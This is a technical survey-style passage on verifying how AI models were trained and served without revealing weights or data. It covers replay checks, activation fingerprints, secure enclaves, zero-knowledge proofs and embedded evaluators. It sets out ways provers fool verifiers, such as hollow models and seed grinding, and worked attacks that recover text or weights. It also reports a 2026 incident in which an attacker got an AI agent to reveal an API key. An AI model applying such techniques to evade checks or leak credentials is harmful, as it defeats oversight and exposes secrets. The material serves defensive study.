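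The trainer can leave the projection unchanged by adding 0.4 to the first weight and subtracting 0.3 from the second. In a large matrix, any such hidden change must alter many weights. The program therefore repeats a random 1% of the steps on the trainer's own hardware and compares its results with the recorded ones, including the value of one randomly chosen weight. If a trainer falsifies 500 steps, the chance that none of them is repeated is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

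The verifier needs the full starting state and the final weights, but no intermediate weights or training data. It sees the training code only as a hash. The record reveals a single weight for each repeated step, but these are a tiny part of the model. Most attacks that compare checkpoints therefore lack the weights they need, except those that use only the starting and final weights, such as the search by Morris and colleagues for substitute training data.

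The record reveals much more about the text. For every passage of a fixed length *L* (32 tokens in the software's example), the program publishes the number

*H* = *d*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sup>*L*−1</sup> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sup>*L*−2</sup> + … + *d*<sub>*L*</sub> modulo *p*,

where *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*L*</sub> are the numbers of the tokens, *a* is a fixed base and *p* a large prime. Anyone with a document can compute the same numbers and look them up in the record. This is the purpose of the system, since it lets outsiders confirm that a test set was not in the training data. It also gives a curious verifier a membership test far more reliable than any based on a model's confidence. A hospital that published such a record would let anyone holding a patient's file check whether the hospital had used it.

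The formula may also let a verifier recover text that it doesn't have. Consecutive passages share every token except the one that leaves and the one that enters. Multiplying the first passage's number by *a* and subtracting the result from the next passage's number cancels the shared tokens, leaving the token that entered minus *a*<sup>*L*</sup> times the token that left.

For example, take passages of two tokens, *a* = 50, *p* = 1009 and a vocabulary numbered 1 to 9. The record contains 157 and then 354. Modulo 1009, 354 − 50 × 157 is 576 and *a*² is 482. The attacker multiplies each possible first token by 482, adds 576 and reduces the sum modulo 1009, looking for a result between 1 and 9. Only a first token of 3 gives one, and the result, 4, is the third token.

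This takes at most 100,288 trials per position for the models in *Training Witnesses*, one for each token in their vocabulary, and a very large prime makes false matches rare. The verifier needs *a* and *p* for lookups, so it could do this from the record alone. Applying an ordinary cryptographic hash to each number before publishing it would block the subtraction and still allow lookups.

The system also depends on the program that writes the record, which runs on the trainer's own machine. The fast version scrambles the program's code to protect it, and assumes that the trainer can't alter the program or imitate its behavior. The formal proof instead assumes a cryptographic method of tying the program to the record.

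### Fingerprints of activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses the activations used to check a model's answers. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It then fits a polynomial through their positions and values and stores only the coefficients. These take 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B over the same 32 tokens.

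The checker runs the same model on the whole text, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial, allowing for small differences between machines. Checking is much faster than writing the answer because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The method can't detect a provider that writes the answer with a cheap model and then runs the expensive one over the text just to produce the record.

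Compression saves storage, but the checker still needs the weights, the prompt and the answer, so the method suits customers who check a public model's answers to their own questions. An auditor checking other people's questions would read all of them, and a provider with a secret model would have to give it to the checker. Someone with the weights could use even the 258 bytes to test a guess at the text.

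Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, criticize TOPLOC for exposing internal states and requiring the checker to have a powerful GPU. In their scheme, the provider commits to the activations and later proves their values at points the verifier chooses, and the verifier doesn't rerun the model. On Llama 2, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's time, and verification took 0.12% of the time needed to produce the answer. A valid proof shows that a value belongs to the committed activations but not that the right model produced them, so the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which points the verifier picks.

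The verifier sees only the activations it asks for. It still receives the model, which it uses to decide which layers matter most, so this scheme doesn't protect secret weights either.

### Moving the check into secure hardware

An enclave lets a program inspect secrets that the verifier never receives. The processor isolates the program and its data from the rest of the machine. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran.

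Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use enclaves in a system called AFTUNE. A client pays a provider to adapt a secret model to the client's data, and wants to know that the provider did the work. The model is too large for an enclave, so AFTUNE divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps:

1. During training, the provider saves the activations and gradients that pass between blocks of layers, along with the weights and optimizer state between blocks of steps. It sends the client only hashes of these.
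2. After training, the client chooses the blocks to audit.
3. An enclave on the provider's side loads each chosen block, compares the saved values with the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. The enclave tells the client whether the results agree within a small tolerance.

The client never sees the weights. It does know the training data, but those are its own.

| Scheme | Weights the verifier receives | Data or prompt | Who repeats the computation |
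|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Two checkpoints per shard, partly noisy | None | Nobody |
| *Training Witnesses* | Starting and final weights, plus scattered single values | Searchable hashes of every passage | A program on the trainer's machine |
| Ong and colleagues | All | Prompt and answer | The verifier |
| Baser and colleagues | All | Prompt and answer | Nobody |
| Jin and colleagues | None | The client's own | An enclave at the provider |

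In an ordinary replay check, opening more segments catches more cheating but also reveals more of the model. With AFTUNE, a larger audit takes longer but shows the client no additional weights. This matters because small audits miss a lot of cheating. For a run on Llama-3.1-8B, auditing 5% of the blocks had an 87% chance of exposing a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps, but auditing half the blocks had a 50% chance of exposing one that tampered with a tenth of the weights at a single step.

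The run used 2,048 training examples and was divided into 128 blocks, each covering 4 layers and 8 steps. Saving and hashing the states raised the training time from 63 to 76 seconds and used 146 gigabytes of storage. Repeating one block in an enclave took 48 seconds, so a single enclave would need about 1 hour 43 minutes to check the whole run, although several could share the work. Running all the training inside an enclave is even less practical, taking 31 times as long as normal for ViT-Large, an image model that is small by current standards. Jin and colleagues use enclaves on ordinary processors because support for them on GPUs and other AI chips is still uneven.

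The guarantee depends on the chip, because a hardware flaw or a leaked signing key would let a provider produce attestations for checks that never ran. The client therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which controls the design and the chain of keys behind the signatures. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on enclaves from their analysis and acknowledge that a compromised enclave would undermine the system.

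Enclaves can also leak through side channels, such as how long a computation takes, which parts of memory it touches or how much power it draws. The program shares its processor with other software, and whoever owns the machine can measure it closely. If the verifier hosts the enclave, it could take these measurements while the program handles the prover's weights, without breaking any rule of the protocol. If the prover hosts it, as in AFTUNE, the main risk is that the prover forges a verdict.

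Side channels can also work against the client. A provider that sees when its enclaves start up can learn how often the client audits and which blocks it prefers to audit, then cheat where audits are rare. Jin and colleagues therefore advise the client to wait until the provider has sent all its hashes before choosing any blocks to audit.

AFTUNE treats the provider as the attacker and the client as the defender, and does not consider a dishonest client. The client specifies the task that runs in the enclave, so a dishonest one could submit a program that hides pieces of the weights in its output. The provider can prevent this by approving one fixed program in advance and releasing the weights only to an enclave whose attestation matches that program. If the program returns only pass or fail for each block, a full audit of the Llama run gives the client at most 128 bits.

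## What do zero-knowledge proofs about AI models hide, and what do they still reveal?

A secure enclave keeps a model's weights from the verifier, but the verifier then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof of training needs no special chip. The prover commits to its data and weights, then proves that the committed weights result from a stated training procedure on the committed data. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the prover has to account for nearly every arithmetic operation in the run. Some newer systems therefore prove a smaller computation, such as the one that produced a single answer or test score.

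### From a training step to a proof

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove that a developer fine-tuned a model by the declared rules. The prover first commits to the starting model, the training examples and a description of the training program, including the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. Then either a public seed determines which examples go into each batch, or the prover hides the choice and proves only that every example belongs to the committed dataset.

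Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover has to rewrite each training step in that form. Take the linear model from the earlier sections, which started with weights and bias of 0 and took one step at learning rate 0.1 on an example with inputs (3, 1) and target 2. If primes mark the new values, the step is correct exactly when these equations hold:

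- *p* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*
- *e* = *p* − *y*
- 10(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub>′) = *e* · *x*<sub>1</sub>
- 10(*w*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>′) = *e* · *x*<sub>2</sub>
- 10(*b* − *b*′) = *e*

The prediction *p* is 0 and the error *e* is −2, so the new values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 satisfy the last three equations. All of these numbers stay hidden from the verifier, which has only commitments to them and a proof that the equations hold.

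Rounding takes more care. A second step on the same example produces a weight of 0.54. If the system stores only tenths, it must round 54 hundredths to 5 tenths, and the prover shows this by writing 54 = 10 × 5 + 4, with a remainder from 0 to 9. However, 10 × 96 + 3 also equals 54 modulo 101, and 96 represents −5, so a cheating prover could flip the sign of the weight. To prevent this, the prover must also show that the quotient lies in a range where the numbers can't wrap around, here from 0 to 9. *ZKBoost* adds range checks like these throughout its proof.

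Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to a few multiplications, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. These checks make the proofs slow. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that up to 48.7% of the equations in proofs of model answers were already implied by the others, and that removing them cut proving time by up to 72.8%. Removing a check that the others don't imply would let a prover claim an answer that the model never gave.

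In the scheme by Akgül and colleagues, each step's proof includes hashes of the weights before and after that step, so the proofs form a chain. The prover then merges neighboring proofs in pairs, replacing each pair with a single proof that it holds valid proofs for both stretches. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 proofs to one, which the verifier checks in under 200 milliseconds, however long the run was.

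The verifier also receives hashes of the starting and final models, the commitment to the dataset, the training program, and any limits on how many examples may come from each category. The examples, gradients and optimizer states stay hidden.

### How much does each step cost?

The first practical proofs of training, published in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple method for sorting records into two classes. Kaizen (2024) extended them to deep networks. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, the prover needed 882 seconds per training step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days to prove. The proof was only 1.63 MB, and the verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds.

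zkDL, published in 2025, proves a step much faster. *ZKBoost* puts it at under one second per batch of 64 examples for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. The networks and machines differed, so the gap between this figure and Kaizen's doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, so the proof covers just the updates to the small matrices that LoRA adds. Their prover takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on texts of 2,048 tokens, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours, or less if several machines share the work.

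*ZKBoost* uses the fact that a decision tree is easier to check than to build. Training builds each tree from the top down, searching at each point for the question that best splits the records. The prover already has the finished trees, so it sorts the records into their final groups, adds up the statistics from the bottom, and shows that no other question would have scored higher. The proof for 100 trees took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast network, depending on the dataset.

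For simple models, a proof can skip the training steps. In a 2025 scheme by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, the prover instead shows that the committed model is close to the best possible model for the committed data. Suppose a model predicts *wx* and the data are two records, (1, 2) and (2, 3). The slope of the loss is 5*w* − 8, which is zero at the best weight, 1.6. If the committed weight is 1.62, the slope is 0.1. The slope changes by 5 for each unit of *w*, so the weight must be within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of the best one. The prover needs only one pass over the data, however many steps training took.

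This works because the loss has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss can be flat in many places, so a slope near zero doesn't show that the model is close to the best one.

### Proving a score or an answer instead

*zkLLMPoT* saves computation by proving only how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor picks a test text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. Proving the loss took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights, which happens once, took another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. These times are sums of separate measurements on synthetic inputs, not timings of a complete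 proof.

The proof shows nothing about which data the trainer used. A model trained on stolen books could pass as easily as one trained on licensed books, since the check depends only on the loss.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves that a committed model gave a particular answer. The prover makes a separate proof for each layer and links the proofs through commitments to the activations that pass between layers. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the proofs would total about 83 KB. Wang timed complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where each took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 Small is 768 wide, and Wang projects about 14 minutes on one graphics card. Even short proofs can be slow to check. Checking took 41 seconds on a single thread for 12 layers no wider than 256, far longer than running such a small model.

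Two other systems prove different facts about hidden models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores from reward models, which rate the answers of other models during training, were computed correctly. Proving each score took 50 to 206 seconds for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves that no small change to a given input would change a model's prediction. This took five minutes for a network with 2.9 million weights.

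| System | What the proof shows | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step followed the stated rule | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step | 1.63 MB |
| Akgül and colleagues | Each fine-tuning step followed the stated program on committed data | LoRA matrices of rank 8 or 16 | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | 4–6 MB for the whole run |
| *ZKBoost* | The trees result from training on the committed data | 100 trees of depth 5 | 19–53 minutes for the whole run | 52–154 GB of messages |
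| *zkLLMPoT* | The committed model has a stated loss on the auditor's text | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MB |
| Wang | The committed model gave this answer | GPT-2 Small | About 14 minutes (projected) | 83 KB |

### Which verifiers do the guarantees cover?

*ZKBoost* claims privacy even against a malicious verifier. The prover and verifier exchange messages throughout the proof, and the verifier keeps a secret number for catching a prover that changes a committed value. Suppose that arithmetic is modulo 101, the secret number is 20, and the verifier also holds a random number, 30, for one hidden value. If that value is 5, the prover holds 5 and a tag, 30 + 5 × 20 = 130, which is 29 modulo 101. To change the value to 6, the prover would need the tag 49, which it can't work out without knowing the 20. The verifier's numbers alone reveal nothing about the 5.

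This method makes proving fast, but the proof convinces only that verifier. Anyone who knows the secret number could make a matching tag for any value, so a regulator could not use the proof to convince a court. The security theorem also assumes that two standard building blocks are secure.

*zkLLMPoT* guarantees zero knowledge only against a semi-honest auditor. It masks both the sum-check messages and the commitments. If the commitments were unmasked, an auditor could easily test guesses about the weights against them, because a proof system rounds weights to a small set of values.

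The protocol has the auditor choose the test text, so an honest-but-curious auditor can choose whatever text would reveal the most and still be following the protocol.

Wang's theorem assumes a proof system that is zero-knowledge against honest verifiers and a hash function that behaves like a random one. Protection against honest verifiers is enough here because the hash function, rather than the verifier, supplies the challenges. But the provider also publishes a hash of the weights without random masking. Anyone with a copy of an open model could hash it the same way and learn whether the provider is serving that model.

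A similar gap affects the version of Akgül and colleagues' scheme that draws batches from a public seed, where the prover reveals the hashes that link each chosen example to the commitment. Because these are plain hashes, a verifier can test for a document it already has, as in a replay check, if it can also work out the source details included in each hash. The version with hidden batches avoids this by proving the link in zero knowledge.

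Liao and colleagues keep inputs, activations and the full set of weights out of the public record. Their auditors, unlike the public, also receive openings, which tie the values in the proof to the committed weights. If an opening exposes an unmasked value of the polynomial that encodes the weights, the auditor learns another equation about the weights from each audit.

### What stays visible?

Every proof in the table is for a model whose architecture is public, because the equations depend on the number and type of layers. The verifier of a proof of training usually also learns the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rate. In *ZKBoost*, the public values include the number of records, the number of facts about each record, and the number and depth of the trees.

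Even the number of records can be sensitive. Suppose a hospital proves that it trained a model on 569 patients in March and on 570 in April. A verifier who knows that one person enrolled in between learns that this person's record was used. The hospital could hide the count by padding the dataset to a fixed size, but proving the padding would take extra computation.

*ZKBoost* has the prover pad each decision tree with dummy nodes to hide its shape. Training cuts off branches that don't improve the predictions, so the shape reveals something about the data. After padding, a tree of depth 5 always has 31 decision nodes and 32 leaves. The prover also hides the starting score, which depends only on the average label and, in a cancer dataset, would reveal what share of the patients had cancer.

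The claimed score or answer is visible too, and a sufficiently large collection of answers can help a competitor train an imitation.

Proving time can also reveal details. In Wang's tests, the proof for the attention part of a layer took 5 seconds at width 32 and 184 seconds at width 256, although the proofs were almost the same size. This difference reveals nothing new if the width is public, but timing could leak information if the software takes shortcuts that depend on secret values. *zkLLMPoT* notes that the prover can skip the zeros that pad the weight tables when it commits to the tables. If it also skipped real weights equal to zero, the proving time would reveal roughly how many there were. Wang explicitly leaves side channels out of scope.

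### How do permitted questions add up?

A developer may answer many questions about the same commitment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors may then request any function of the data and weights, and each result comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct.

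Suppose an auditor asks how many patients in the data have diabetes, and the answer is 412. It then asks for the same count without people born on a certain day in a certain village, and the answer is 411. If the auditor knows that only one patient fits that description, it now knows that this patient has diabetes, even though it asked only for totals and both proofs are perfectly zero-knowledge.

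An auditor can combine proven losses in the same way. Take the linear model with weights 0.6 and 0.2 and bias 0.2, where the loss is ½(prediction − target)². The auditor asks for the loss on input (0, 0) with target 0 and then with target 1, and gets 0.02 and 0.32. For any prediction *p*, the second loss minus the first is 0.5 − *p*. Here that difference is 0.3, so *p* is 0.2, which is the bias. Two more losses at (1, 0) and two at (0, 1) reveal the predictions 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting the bias from each gives the two weights, so the auditor learns the whole model from six proofs.

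A language model has far too many weights to recover this way with a few questions, but an auditor can still learn what it memorized. The loss in *zkLLMPoT* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. Suppose the loss is 31.0 on "Anna Meyer was treated for" and 31.2 after adding "asthma", which we can treat as a single token. The difference of 0.2 means the model gave "asthma" a probability of e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 82%. Adding "migraine" instead gives a loss of 36.0, so its probability is 0.7%. The auditor can reasonably suspect that the training data included Anna Meyer's file.

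Testing 100 diagnoses would take the prover less than two hours at the reported speeds. *zkLLMPoT* lists the loss on one chosen text as a possible membership check, so a verifier can ask this kind of question while following the protocol.

The developer can limit what the auditor learns by agreeing on the questions in advance or capping their number. It can also prove only that a loss is below a threshold. This slows the auditor down, but an auditor who picks the thresholds can still narrow down the loss, as with the salary in the first section.

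### What does hiding the model cost the verifier?

A verifier that replays training steps can notice something odd in the data or weights even if nobody told it to look. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can rely only on the statement being proved, so the designer has to anticipate each way of cheating and include a condition that rules it out.

A proof of training shows that the model came from the committed dataset, but not that the dataset is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) therefore assumes that someone has authenticated the data, and notes that other work on proofs of training does the same. Without this authentication, a prover could make up a dataset that produces the model it wants, then truthfully prove that it trained the model on that dataset.

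A proof of training also needs to restrict how the random seed is chosen. Tan and colleagues showed that a prover that can choose the seed can train many times and keep the run that produces the bias it wants. Every step of that run is correct, so an ordinary proof of training would pass. Training in *ZKBoost* involves no random choices, so the attack doesn't apply there.

Liao and colleagues tested what happens when the statement being proved leaves out the context of an answer. They took an ordinary proof that a model had produced a score and swapped details of the surrounding service in six ways. The proof stayed valid each time, so someone could have attached a real score to the wrong job. Their system ties the score to a particular request, model and configuration, and it rejected every swap. However, it doesn't prove that the raw text was correctly converted into the numbers that enter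 the model.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that declares a large model but fills it with weights that contribute almost nothing to the computation. As an analogy, suppose a provider claims to multiply each input by ten secret numbers, and commits to 7 and nine 1s. For the input 6, it multiplies once, gets 42, and can validly prove that multiplying 6 by all ten committed numbers gives 42. In a hollow language model, some layers pass their input through unchanged and wide layers use only a small part of their width, so a much smaller model inside the large one computes the output.

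The provider saves money by answering most queries with the small model and proving only the answers that someone audits. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system isn't broken. It correctly shows that the committed weights produce the answer under the declared architecture, but not how much computation the answer took. They found public descriptions, including a glossary by the crypto-wallet maker Ledger, that treat such proofs as confirmation of a model's size.

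The verifier can't tell a hollow model from a full one using the proofs alone, because the proofs would then reveal something about the weights, which zero knowledge rules out. A prover can't do the reverse and disguise a large model as a small one, because the equations for a small architecture have no room for the extra weights.

Proving a stronger statement can rule out hollow weights, but the prover has to disclose more or do more computation. Akgül and colleagues tie the frozen weights to a public starting model. This prevents the provider from replacing them with weights that do nothing, but the provider has to disclose which model it started from. A proof of the full training run would also make it much harder to use weights designed by hand, but the prover would have to prove every step. A proof of the model's score, as in *zkLLMPoT*, takes much less computation and shows that the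 model performs well, but a small model inside a hollow one could earn the same score.

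## When is it reasonable to assume that a verifier will only look?

*zkLLMPoT* and Wang's *NanoZK* guarantee privacy only against a verifier that follows the protocol. The verifier in *NanoZK* chooses no challenges, but *zkLLMPoT* needs an auditor who takes part, so somebody has to judge how that auditor is likely to behave.

### Cheating can leave evidence

The main reason to expect a verifier to follow the protocol is that breaking it can leave evidence, which matters to an auditor with a contract, a license or a reputation to lose. In the altered Schnorr protocol, a challenge of 0 reveals the key. An honest verifier would almost never draw 0 at realistic key sizes, so a transcript with that challenge is nearly conclusive evidence of cheating. The prover can use the transcript as evidence in court only if the verifier signed its challenge, because otherwise the prover could have written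 it alone.

Whether a penalty is large enough to deter cheating depends on the probability of catching a cheat, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor ε. Suppose a secret is worth $10 million to an auditor, and the contract sets a $30 million penalty for rigging a challenge. If the prover catches a rigged challenge half the time (ε = 1/2), the expected penalty is $15 million, which is more than the secret is worth.

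Some rigged challenges look honest, though. A dishonest verifier can obtain a Schnorr signature by sending a hash as the challenge. The hash looks random, so the prover finds out only if the signature turns up somewhere.

The assumption also saves computation, by a factor of about 72 in Schnorr's case. But the saving is often much smaller, because it takes little extra computation to have the verifier commit to its challenge in advance or to draw the segments for a replay check publicly. When a designer can remove the verifier's choices this easily, there is little reason to trust the verifier with them. An honest-verifier protocol is still a useful first step, because the conversions to full zero knowledge start from one.

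### Thieves who read the logs

A verifier's records can reach someone who never took part in the protocol. A thief who copies an honest verifier's logs can't send any challenges, so the thief can be treated as honest but curious, whatever their intentions. Honest-verifier zero knowledge protects the prover from such a thief, so it is useful even when the verifier is completely trustworthy.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, came close to such a breach (METR, 2026). Its work gives it access to unreleased models and confidential information. In May 2026, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive model outputs. An independent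 security researcher reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR believes they never discovered how to exploit it.

A thief who had taken an honest evaluator's records could have learned whatever they contained, because the records were ordinary model outputs with no simulator to show that they were harmless.

In a different kind of incident two months earlier, an attacker found a METR researcher's poorly protected server, got an AI agent running there to reveal a key for using AI models, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models. But someone who steals a key can ask their own questions, which makes them a malicious verifier, and a guarantee for honest verifiers would not cover them. The incident also weakens the argument from evidence. The theft left a large trace in the usage figures, but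 METR missed it for weeks because its own experiments routinely use huge amounts of computation.

### What a contract can't detect

The prover gets no comparable evidence when a verifier is curious. An auditor with copies of two checkpoints can divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias on its own computer, without sending anyone an unusual message. The deterrence factor is essentially zero, so even a $30 million penalty would do almost nothing to deter this. A contract can forbid the analysis, but the prover would at best notice its results, for instance if a rival released a suspiciously similar product. The prover would then still have to prove where the rival got the idea.

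This objection is strongest for checks that give the verifier real data. In a replay check, a verifier that only looks can still steal a checkpoint, because seeing it is enough to copy it. In an honest-verifier zero-knowledge proof, a verifier that follows the protocol can study the transcript without learning the secret. Assuming that the verifier is honest therefore protects a secret only when someone has also shown that an honest verifier learns nothing about it.

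Whether the assumption is reasonable also depends on the verifier's motives. A regulator may want evidence for a different case, a competitor may want the training recipe, and a state may want the model itself. Some of them can get what they want without breaking a rule. For example, the auditor in *zkLLMPoT* is allowed to choose any test text, including a sentence about Anna Meyer's diagnosis.

Even a verifier with no interest in the secrets can leak them. In its published confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns staff about meeting titles shown on displays outside rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets on topics they may have inside knowledge of. It also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. If METR denies having access to company A's new model and then declines to comment on company B's, listeners can guess that it has access to B's.

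### Two honest verifiers can learn more than one

Several verifiers who each learn nothing alone can still recover the secret together. The section on short proofs used a polynomial that hides the secrets 3 and 5 with enough randomness for one opening. Suppose the prover reuses it with two auditors, one of whom opens it at *X* = 4 and the other at *X* = 2. Either value alone fits every possible pair of secrets. But if the auditors combine their values, they get the equation 3*a* − 8*b* = −31 modulo 101, where *a* and *b* are the secrets. If they also know that both secrets are single digits, only 3 and 5 fit.

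Fresh randomness for each auditor prevents this, but other leaks need more planning. If one auditor receives the seed for the noise in a private training run and another receives the checkpoints, together they can subtract the noise. Secure multiparty computation handles such cases by requiring a simulator for the combined view of every coalition up to a stated size. A designer who expects several auditors needs the same requirement and has to decide how many of them might cooperate.

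One organization can also learn the secrets of several provers. METR has a team inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI plans to let METR study its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will be able to sample checkpoints from that run. The two companies compete, so what METR learns at one could be valuable to the other.

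METR's rules are meant to keep such knowledge apart. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code that colleagues can't open. These rules limit what one careless or dishonest employee can reveal, but the companies have to trust METR to enforce them.

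### Records that become readable later

A verifier who can't learn anything from a record today may still gain by keeping it. For example, an auditor might have kept a file of coarsely rounded gradients and failed to recover the text from them with the older attack, DAGER. With the newer attack, TIGER, that auditor could now recover most of the text without asking the prover for anything more.

For this reason, it matters which part of a proof depends on a hard problem. Take the commitment 2<sup>*m*</sup> · 3<sup>*s*</sup> modulo 23 from the section on short proofs. A prover who commits to 8 with *s* = 4 sends 13, but 13 is also the commitment to 9 with *s* = 8. Someone who later discovers that 3 = 2<sup>8</sup> can calculate such alternatives, which would let them cheat as a prover. They still can't tell whether the prover committed to 8 or 9, because both fit 13 equally well.

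Secrecy has to last as long as the secret matters, which for a patient's file may be 60 years. Soundness in a live proof has to last only until the verifier accepts, since nobody can go back and cheat in a finished exchange. So it is usually better for soundness, rather than secrecy, to depend on a problem being hard to solve. Published proofs are a partial exception, because a later reader has to know that the proof existed before anyone solved the problem.

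### A data trust and a treaty

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a verifier with legal duties to the public. A national data trust would collect text from the internet and feedback from paid annotators, and license both to commercial AI developers for a share of their revenue. It would also check that developers who claim to use only the trust's data do so, and could do this itself or through legally bound third parties. Its trustees would have to act in the public's interest and report regularly to the legislature.

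A trust that already owns the training data would learn little about an honest developer's data from a replay check, but it could learn a lot about the weights and the training method. The trust would also negotiate royalties with the companies it checks. By studying their checkpoints, it could estimate how much its data improved their models and raise its price, without breaking any rule of the protocol. Laws and reports to a legislature might stop the trust from publishing a model, but they probably wouldn't stop it from using what it learned in a negotiation. Having separate staff for checking and licensing would help, as would a check that never shows the trust the weights.

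An agreement between rival states gives even less reason to assume good behavior. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to check whether states keep to rules on AI computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Three use security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. A state that uses all six is spying on the other as well as carrying out the agreed checks, so a protocol that protects privacy only if the verifying state follows it would be a poor choice.

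The paper proposes a system in which neither state has to trust the other's equipment. Both states would vet the interception devices, and a small computing cluster that both can physically secure would analyze the recordings. The paper warns that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and it suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

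Secure hardware shifts the trust to another party, which in AFTUNE, the 2026 enclave scheme, is the chip's manufacturer. A company and its client may both be willing to trust a large chipmaker, but two rival states may not be, especially if the chipmaker is based in one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips.

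### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. A month later, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the evaluators see the information and tell the public what they conclude.

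METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was almost the reverse of a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier learned a great deal and contracts limited what it could pass on. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

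A committee of the UK Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee is like someone who reads the record of a live proof. METR took part and may be convinced, but everyone else has to take its word.

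OpenAI chose tighter conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and lists protocols that include a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The assessors may see model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot by the research group Transluce. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member, supplies the devices they use on site, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

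Having assessors work on the prover's devices limits the problems that a contract alone can't solve. The records needn't leave the building, so assessors can't easily pool them with others or keep them to improve their methods, and a thief who breaks into the assessor's own systems won't find them there. The prover can also log which files an assessor opens, which may reveal snooping. But the prover could then see which tests the verifier runs, and prepare for them. Assessors can still remember ideas, which is presumably one reason for the cool-off periods.

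A prover that can approve or refuse each request is well protected against a verifier that asks for too much, but it can also use refusals to hide false segments. If 10 of a run's 1,000 segments are false and the prover may refuse ten requests, it can refuse those ten, and the replay check will never catch it. To address this, Transluce publicly reports what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests going further and treating a refusal as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

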